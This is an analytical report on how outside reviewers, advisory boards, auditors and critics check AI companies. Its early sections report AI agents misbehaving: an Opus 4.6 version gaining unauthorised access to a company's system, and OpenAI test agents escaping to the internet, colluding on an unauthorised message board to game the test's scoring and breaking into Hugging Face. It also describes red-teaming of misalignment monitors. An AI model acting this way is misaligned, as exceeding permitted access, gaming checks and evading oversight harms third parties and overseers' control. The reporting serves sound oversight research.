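Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real company's system during a cybersecurity evaluation in January 2026. Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR's statement was accurate because the model was not yet in public use in January. But the incident was an example of the undetected misaligned behaviour that METR had warned in March might exist.

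### What the later reviews added

The May review was much harsher about Anthropic's reasoning. In March METR had found nearly all the evidence clearly presented and most of the argument sound. In May it wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. Besides the problems with the survey, METR objected that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research. AI could also be dangerous if it greatly sped up AI research while people still did part of the work.

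As in March, METR wrote one review of the original report and another that took account of the changes Anthropic planned to make. Despite those changes, the second, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, repeats METR's main criticism that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

By autumn METR was measuring the partial speed-up that it had accused Anthropic of overlooking. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain that was. When METR included models from all developers, scores were rising 1.4 times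 as fast as before.

In its joint text, METR says only that Anthropic's models may have crossed the early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, as saying that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's framework, it looks as if the threshold "has already been crossed". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The two statements are compatible, since an organisation has to find words that all its reviewers accept, but Cotra's is clearer for a reader who wants to know whether a rule applies.

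Mowshowitz reports that the assessment led many people to expect very powerful AI sooner. Their surprise surprised him, because the labs had been saying much the same thing. The November work clearly influenced what outsiders believed, but this doesn't show that it changed what Anthropic did. Mowshowitz also wants Congress to obtain the unredacted version, by subpoena if necessary.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review of the misalignment section as relatively lightweight and say they had agreed to do it before Anthropic offered METR deeper access. The October and November reviews appeared after Anthropic had published the August report, so they could lead to a correction or a better report next time, but they could not influence what Anthropic first told the public.

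### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The AI agents in the test were not supposed to have access to the open internet, but they gained it and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI states that its customers' data was unaffected. It disclosed the incident on 21 July and agreed to let METR and Redwood investigate.

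*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the terms and results. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators took no payment. Their agreement covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the incident period. The agents had been passing one another messages without permission since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

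They found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this cheating, and about 700 agents joined it. In their written reasoning, the motive they gave most often was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. Many tried to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer, but they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

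OpenAI's report matches this account on the main facts, including the message board and the two models, but its tone differs in places. Its introduction describes the agents' actions as a by-product of attempts to solve the evaluation, while Greenblatt describes a long collective effort to get credit without solving it. OpenAI does discuss that kind of reward hacking later in the report, as one of the lessons of the incident.

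The two accounts differ most in the period they cover. OpenAI's begins two months earlier, with warnings that its staff missed or underestimated:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
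- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down and added protections.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. The agents were on the internet again the next day.
- On 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to Hugging Face.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the message board meant. So the facts that reflect worst on OpenAI's management came from OpenAI itself. The outside investigators could not have found them, because they had agreed to examine only one week and not to review the company's response.

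This shows some candour, but METR and Redwood did not check whether OpenAI's account was complete. Greenblatt says they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and that confirming its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI did bring in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

OpenAI says the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected that the agents' behaviour was unsafe. If so, the incident happened because working protections were not switched on, which is much easier to fix than protections that don't work. METR and Redwood could not assess this claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was one of the excluded subjects.

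Reviewers have since tested a related safeguard directly. METR lists an October 2026 exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned behaviour and discovered a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic for three weeks in March and found several. This kind of work gives a developer a list of vulnerabilities to fix, and anyone with the same access can later check whether it has fixed them.

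OpenAI responded to the incident with a plan covering containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The company says the outside assessment informed its own analysis, and the investigators' account of why the agents cheated probably helped with the alignment part. But most of the plan deals with security and detection, which the investigators had no mandate to examine. OpenAI would have had to fix those after such a break-in even without an outside review.

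### Can METR act as a check?

Anthropic's offer to embed METR drew the most direct criticism of METR's role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No", because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and by that standard METR might have to turn down the work.

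Gyges's point about authority concerned Anthropic, but it applies at least as well to the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI defined the period, supplied the transcripts and could have refused any outside inquiry. Greenblatt, who helped report the results and so has an interest in the matter, called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent for independent investigation of such incidents. Both views can be right, since OpenAI voluntarily gave outsiders unusual access to embarrassing material.

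The complaint about staff may weaken with time. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to pay for risk assessments and incident investigations. The terms of its work have also improved. In March Anthropic could veto a review outright, and METR said it wanted future checks to cover redactions only. Jurkovic and colleagues were still working under a veto in October. But Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that, under an arrangement Anthropic announced that month, METR's team can publish its conclusions without a veto. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions, and used it heavily in November.

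METR has agreed with Anthropic five times out of five, which could mean either that the risks really were low or that METR was too timid to disagree. Its arguments are more revealing than its verdicts. In May it wrote that the company's report failed to support its own conclusion, and in November it suggested that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. A reviewer that wanted mainly to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have made these criticisms in public. But METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous, so nobody knows how either side would behave.

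### Changes before, after and because of a review

Some changes that seem to result from METR's reviews came before them. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, two months before METR reviewed that part of the report. At the end of August, Anthropic announced improvements to its security and alignment work, when it was still planning an independent review by METR of the incidents that had prompted them.

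Other changes followed a review, with no sign that the review caused them. In March, METR complained that Anthropic had not properly examined whether Opus 4.6 could recognise its tests. In the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR's complaint may have prompted this, but many researchers, including Anthropic's own, were worrying about the same problem in 2026. A developer could settle such questions by publishing which recommendations it had adopted, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

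The clearest case of a review prompting a developer to change something came before METR had reviewed anything. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's review of the company's cybersecurity incidents, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and in it they found the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic informed everyone affected. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incident as serious.

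Anthropic might eventually have found the fourth break-in on its own, but it had already searched once and disclosed three incidents, so it had little reason to look again until someone outside the company was due to read the files. An internal audit team could create some of the same pressure by demanding complete records. METR's findings played no part in this discovery, so counting adopted recommendations understates the good that reviews do.

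### Release decisions

METR's accounts of the gpt-oss review and the March 2026 review are very detailed, but neither mentions a developer delaying, narrowing or cancelling a release because of what METR found. The other cases include no clear example either. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the hacking in July, so that investigation could not have affected a launch. The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly concerned models already in use. METR reviewed gpt-oss early enough to affect its release, but the terms of the review did not cover whether to release it.

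METR has also tested several models shortly before release, when its findings might still have affected the launch. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to establish the limit of what the model could do. METR concluded from these results, background knowledge and a little extra information from Anthropic that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks. A reviewer whose test can't find a model's upper limit has trouble giving a firm reason to stop or approve a launch.

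The September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 had a different limitation. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. METR did not assess the model's alignment or its compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so even an alarming result would not have shown that Anthropic had broken one of its own rules. Anthropic could edit the summary, which METR then approved for the model's system card.

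Developers sometimes hold a model back. According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei listed delaying Mythos among the costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, in a public reply to a critic in October. Amodei cited the delay as evidence of Anthropic's own restraint, and it doesn't show that an outsider's finding prompted it. The work of the British and American government institutes is clearer evidence of outside influence, since developers have fixed safety problems that the institutes found before release. Those fixes changed safeguards, and the models still went on sale.

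An outside finding may have delayed a launch without the public knowing. To show this, someone would have to publish the developer's original plan, what the reviewer found, and why the plan changed. If a company keeps its launch dates private and postpones a model for a month on a reviewer's advice, it will look to outsiders as though the model wasn't ready.

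## Advisory boards and uninvited critics

Outsiders on a company's advisory board can learn about a product while the company can still cancel it. They may see plans that no customer or journalist has seen, and managers have at least agreed to listen to them. But the company appoints them, usually has no duty to follow their advice, and can end the arrangement. A company cannot dismiss uninvited critics, but they normally see only the finished product and public documents, and can put pressure on the company only by publishing.

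### Google's nine-day council

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to consider the hardest questions its AI work raised, such as those about facial recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) said the council would meet four times that year, inform Google's work and publish a summary of its discussions. Google did not give the council the power to stop or change anything.

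Google's staff objected to the council's membership. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had argued against legal protections for gay and transgender people. Another ran a company that develops autonomous systems for the defence industry. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported that 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed a protest letter by 1 April. The signatories wanted representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of such decisions. A third member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had already withdrawn.

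Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. The council had no time to give advice, so nobody learned whether Google would have followed it. The employees who signed the letter had no seats on the council, but they had more effect on its future than its members did. They got rid of a council they disliked, but Google did not replace it with the kind they had asked for.

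### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and is the main supplier of body cameras to American police, had a board that lasted much longer. The board's 12 members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. They could only advise, but Axon had committed to consulting them.

For about four years the arrangement worked fairly well. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credit the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting a tool for collecting social media data withdrawn. Advisers see what a company is considering making, so they can object before anyone builds or buys it. The nine also valued being able to warn the public and lawmakers about what was coming.

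The board then spent more than a year considering a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial, in which police would have used the drone only where it might keep them from firing a gun. Because Axon could go ahead anyway, the board also specified the controls a responsible trial would need.

A few weeks later a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far bigger plan, to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to live surveillance cameras. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings, and its former chair, Barry Friedman, had begged Smith not to go public without consulting it. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June, including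 Miles Brundage, who later founded AVERI. Smith denied exploiting the tragedy. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) quotes his argument that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety.

The advisers' vote had not stopped Smith, but his public quarrel with most of the ethics board led Axon to pause the project as the members resigned. Members can resign only once, though, and afterwards they no longer see the company's plans.

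By April 2023 Axon was again writing about "less-lethal robotic payloads", and in July it bought a Belgian maker of military drones. Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring the idea and had no product for sale. The old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. The new board advises on "a limited number of products per year". An Axon executive vice president leads it, though Axon calls it independent.

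The board's earlier success did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that check faces against watch lists of about 7,000 people. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a report that Sentinel Colorado carried, that Axon should publish the evidence that the technology had improved enough. Smith said the technology had become significantly more accurate and called the test early-stage research. He may be right, and a company should be free to change its mind when a technology improves. But the board that had judged the earlier version no longer existed, so it could not assess the improvement.

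### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes a group of specialists in psychology, psychiatry and technology design who advise the company on how ChatGPT affects its users. OpenAI created the council after families had begun to sue the company over the deaths of ChatGPT users. It wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make", which meant that the council could not veto them. Some members had already advised OpenAI informally on parental controls, and their comments affected the tone of the messages that tell parents their child may be in distress.

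The council's first known disagreement with OpenAI was over "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. Sam Altman announced the plan on X hours after OpenAI had introduced the council. When OpenAI briefed members in January 2026, they unanimously opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and children would get access to erotica. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

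OpenAI planned to keep children out of adult mode with software that estimates a user's age, but at one point this software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have misclassified around 12 million children. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI responded that its software performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system is foolproof.

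In March OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely, so the council got the result it wanted. It is much less clear that the council caused it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, describes several other pressures:

- Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out.
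- Employees asked what the feature had to do with OpenAI's mission.
- Investors saw a "relatively small upside" and a large risk to the company's reputation.

The Next Web suggests the investors may have been decisive. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI kept working on the feature for weeks after its advisers unanimously objected. The council may still have helped by giving sceptical employees and investors an expert opinion to cite, particularly once the "suicide coach" remark leaked to the press. Without that leak, the public might not have known that the council had objected.

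OpenAI followed its advisers more readily when they were helping to build something. In May 2026 it launched a safeguard that lets an adult user name a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation before OpenAI sends any alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) credits the council, along with a network of more than 260 doctors and the American Psychological Association. With that many advisers, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the council contributed.

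Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* reported that the council had eight members at launch. By June 2026, OpenAI's announcement listed six, with no explanation for the missing two. They may have left for ordinary reasons, but outsiders cannot rule out a disagreement unless OpenAI or the former members explain the change.

### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, a power that none of these boards had. Fortune's October 2026 article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* describes how this works now that Anthropic sells shares to the public. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they do not profit personally when the share price rises. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything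 except those board seats.

If management ignored serious warnings, the Trust could elect directors who would listen, whereas Axon's advisers, in a similar position, could only resign. But replacing directors takes time, and a launch decision may take only days. The Trust also probably relies on the company for much of what it knows. Its power has no end date, but Anthropic's rules allow that power to be amended.

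A quicker option would be an outside review, which the Trust had not requested when the August 2026 risk report came out. Zvi wrote that in the trustees' place he would "at minimum" request one next time. METR later reviewed parts of that report under an agreement with Anthropic's management, which could be a reason for the Trust not to request its own review. But a reviewer hired by the Trust could report to the trustees, and management would find it harder to limit the scope or drop the reviewer afterwards.

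### Gender Shades

The best-measured case of uninvited criticism concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) tested three such products, from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. They needed no permission because anyone could pay to submit photographs and see the results.

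"Gender Shades" tested three companies' gender classifiers on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. It labelled each portrait by sex and skin tone, and reported error rates separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's overall error rate was about 6%, but its product made no errors on lighter-skinned men and misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women. The IBM and Face++ products each misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

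Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* and added two companies the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error on everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
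| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions by then, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The two companies it had not named still performed about as badly as the others had in 2017.

Face analysis was improving quickly in those years, so some of the fall might have happened without the audit. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is meant to account for this, but nobody had tested those two in 2017, and they could have been improving too. Amazon is unlikely to have improved as much as the other three companies. If its error rate had fallen by 18 points, the smallest fall among those three, it would have started at about 49%, roughly the rate expected from random guessing. Kairos would have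 started at about 40%, which is more plausible.

The companies may also have improved more on the test than in ordinary use. They knew from the published audit which groups and what kind of photograph the researchers had used, and a politician's official portrait is much easier to read than a blurred face on a street camera. IBM tested its new version on similar photographs and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. Part of that gap probably arose because IBM counted only answers to which its software assigned high confidence. The improvement could also be a coincidence, since there were only five companies and the researchers did not assign them at random. Even so, the audit probably caused much of it, because the three companies learned of a specific, embarrassing fault and released new versions within months.

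Amazon disputed the second audit. It said the researchers had tested an outdated version of its product. It also said they had tested face *analysis*, which guesses a person's attributes, while police use face *recognition*, which matches a face to a name. A product can indeed be bad at one and good at the other. But Amazon was selling the analysis product too, and dozens of AI researchers publicly defended the audit.

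In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to American police. The Associated Press attributes the industry's retreat to civil liberties campaigners and the wider debate about racial injustice, and lists studies of biased results among the biggest concerns. Gender Shades supplied some of that evidence, but political pressure had more effect than measurement at that point, since companies that had fixed their error rates in 2018 had no technical reason to stop selling two years later. In 2022 Microsoft also withdrew the feature that Gender Shades had tested, which guessed people's gender.

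Buolamwini and Gebru had some advantages that critics of frontier developers often lack. Every photograph they tested had a right answer, they could learn all they needed from the product's outputs, and a company could fix the fault without giving up the product.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute asks experts to judge how safely companies develop AI, because no single test can measure it. Its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and preparation for extreme risks.

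The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. They gave the results to seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each area the reviewer knew about. Reviewers decided for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged the reviewers' grades within each area, and then averaged the six areas.

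Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both C). Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on preparing for extreme risks.

Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but a score of 2.3 would have kept it at C+. xAI's score of 0.65 was 0.05 short of a D-. One of the ten indicators on information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. If the reviewers had weighted those ten indicators equally, a top mark instead of a zero for the survey would have added about 0.07 to xAI's overall score, enough to turn its F into a D-. But the reviewers were free to weight the indicators differently and keep their individual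 grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the survey made the difference. The scores are more useful for separating the top three companies from the bottom three than for ranking companies with similar scores.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and often cannot determine whether a company does little or only discloses little. It left out security for model weights because companies reveal so little about it.

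The institute also campaigns against the development of superintelligence. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely. A company can have careful safety practices and still reject that policy. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a campaign group that was in a legal dispute with OpenAI in 2025. Her grades for OpenAI may have been fair, but readers cannot see them.

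There is little evidence that companies have changed their practices because of the index. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, which looks like a response to the index. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks in the same period, and the institute itself connects this with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. The top four companies also weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, although the index penalises this.

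The survey has had a more definite effect, because it gets companies to disclose information. Five of the nine companies answered its questions in 2026, including ones about their whistleblowing policies and financial ties to outside evaluators. Reviewers and customers can use those answers even if no company changes anything to get a better grade.

### Accounts, lawsuits and subpoenas

Critics who test a product without permission may be breaking its terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to get around its safeguards, which is what a red-teamer tries to do. The simplest penalty is to close the critic's account. Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Developers need such rules to stop people with bad intentions, and their software may not be able to distinguish a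 researcher from a criminal. But the rules also let developers shut out critics who embarrass them.

Lawsuits are rarer and more frightening. In 2023, the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its reports about hate speech on the site. X claimed that the group had breached its terms by collecting the data and had cost it advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. The group won at that stage, but it had to pay for lawyers. A doctoral student without an organisation's support might have withdrawn the report.

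In 2025 OpenAI served several of its critics with subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents. Elon Musk was suing to stop OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, and OpenAI suspected he was behind some of the groups campaigning against it. NBC News counted at least seven non-profits that received subpoenas. One was Encode, whose lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Another was the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for the group's communications with journalists, politicians and former OpenAI employees about the restructuring, and that insurers later refused to cover the group.

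Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them.

Kwon had a reasonable case for asking Encode about Musk, because Encode had chosen to take part in the litigation. That argument does not explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill, and it is weaker for groups that had not joined the case. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, a small group that receives such a demand must spend time and money on lawyers, and people who speak to it in confidence may hesitate to do so again.

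Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed a two-part remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith, provided they follow rules for reporting what they find and avoid harming anyone. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for that work. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, the developer could let a trusted outside body approve people in advance, or let suspended researchers appeal.

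Both promises would be voluntary, so a developer could write them narrowly or withdraw them. A law would be harder to undo, but legislators would have to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher. As a smaller step, some researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks, to study bias and other faults in AI models. The office refused in October 2024, partly because it thought the main obstacles were companies' terms and account bans, which the exemption would not have changed. The safe harbour proposal addresses both obstacles. It would not have protected Encode or the Midas Project, which were campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring when the subpoenas arrived.

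### The case against uninvited critics

Companies complain, sometimes correctly, that outside critics lack context. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised stronger protections, including safety notifications to parents "in limited high-risk situations". In October the campaign group Common Sense Media published its Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). The institute's testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, and asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product. They openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived.

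The testers could not see why the alerts failed. OpenAI's software may have missed the messages, or it may have detected them but not classified the situation as high-risk. These faults need different repairs, and only OpenAI has the records that would show which one occurred. The testers also couldn't measure how often real teenagers have such conversations or how many real alerts reach parents. But these gaps don't excuse OpenAI's failure to keep its promise, because a parent who relies on the alerts is equally uninformed whatever the cause.

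Critics also have a reason to sound alarmed. A campaign group needs attention and donations, and "unacceptable" attracts more of both than "mixed". The institute reported that some protections had worked, including ChatGPT's refusal to take part in explicit sexual roleplay. The press coverage was starker, with the headline *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Anyone who saw only that headline would not have learned that any protections worked. Developers have the opposite incentive, as their launch announcements show, so readers have reason to be wary of both and to look for the test results.

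Outsiders' mistakes can be hard to correct. News reports about adult mode disagreed on the error rate of OpenAI's age software. The Decoder reported that it had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, while The Next Web wrote that it might misclassify about 10% of all users. The second figure could include many adults whom the software took for children, an error that annoys those adults but does not expose a child to erotica. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing its test results, but a company may prefer to leave the confusion in place rather than release data that would lead to new stories. Critics also face little pressure to correct their own mistakes, particularly if the company is unpopular.

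Critics can catch some of their own errors by showing the company their findings before they publish. Buolamwini and Gebru did this, and Raji and Buolamwini recommend it, borrowing the idea from computer security, where researchers tell a company about a flaw privately and give it a fixed time to respond. The company can point out mistakes and start fixing the flaw, but it can't stop publication. This works best when a critic has found a specific fault. It is less useful to the Midas Project, which often complains that a company has broken a promise, or to the Future of Life Institute, which disagrees with developers partly about whether they should build such powerful systems at all.

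## Affected communities: who they are and what say they can have

An *affected community* is a group of people who bear the effects of an AI system, whether or not they use it or chose it. *Appendix A* to the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly covers everyone whom an AI system affects directly or indirectly, even if they never interact with it. Advisers and campaigners often speak about such people without being among them.

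In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using software to score families reported to its child welfare hotline for suspected maltreatment. The software's users are the county's staff, who decide whether to investigate, and the affected community is the families.

A *representative sample* of the county's residents would include few of these families. If one adult in 200 had been through an investigation, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five such adults, and the other 995 could outvote them on every question. *Advocacy groups* may know the families well, but the groups choose their own positions, and the families cannot vote them out.

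The county blurred these distinctions. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents about public-sector surveillance and scoring systems in three American places, including the county. The county wrote that it had sought the community's input at various meetings, six of them specific to the project. But the stakeholders in its records were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents shows an affected family taking part.

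Stand-ins can still be useful. An ombudsman who handles hundreds of complaints may notice a pattern that no single family could see. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a city's public list of its algorithms, used ombudsmen and civil society groups as its outside participants for this kind of expertise. But stand-ins may not want the same things as the people they represent. When the ACLU, a civil liberties group, commented on a 2022 draft of NIST's framework, it asked for affected communities to be "key decision-makers". Many people in those communities would probably agree, but the request came from an advocacy group.

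### Where the definition gets difficult

Job applicants whom a screening program rejects fit the definition, since the employer is the program's user. But they are hard to consult, because many never learn that software rejected them, and they may have nothing in common except having applied for the same job.

Data labellers tag images or rate answers so that a model can learn from them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, point out that hired online workers labelled ImageNet, the collection of millions of pictures on which much image recognition depends. Labellers should count as an affected community even if nobody ever uses the system on them, because the developer's choices affect their pay and conditions. That gives them a strong claim to influence those conditions, but no special claim to decide what the finished model may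 tell a patient.

Artists whose work developers used in training have lost some control over it, and may now compete with the resulting models. It would be odd to call them participants because, as *Power to the People?* (2022) puts it, "to participate, requires knowing that one is participating." Some artists use image generators every day, so they are both users and members of an affected community.

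People who live near a data centre may never use the models that run in it. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists their worries as water and electricity demand, noise, land use and pressure on the local grid. A definition of affected communities that included only people affected by a model's answers would leave these residents out. But their claim is about the data centre, and living near it gives them no more authority than anyone else over how a chatbot behaves.

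The term "affected community" is most useful when a system's effects fall much harder on some people than on others. If the risk is a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that a model helped someone start, the affected community is everyone. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, reserves public participation for the people "most likely to be affected", but nobody can say in advance who they would be in such a catastrophe. A representative sample or an elected government is then a more sensible way to hear from people.

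### Degrees of say

Most discussions of how much say people should have go back to *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). The paper is about American programmes to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. Officials in these programmes boasted of involving residents, and Sherry Arnstein ranked the forms of involvement by how far residents could determine the outcome.

Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents over or "cure" them. She calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism when officials offer nothing more. Residents can receive information, give their views and even sit on a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three rungs, residents negotiate as equals (partnership), hold most of the seats (delegated power) or run the programme themselves (citizen control).

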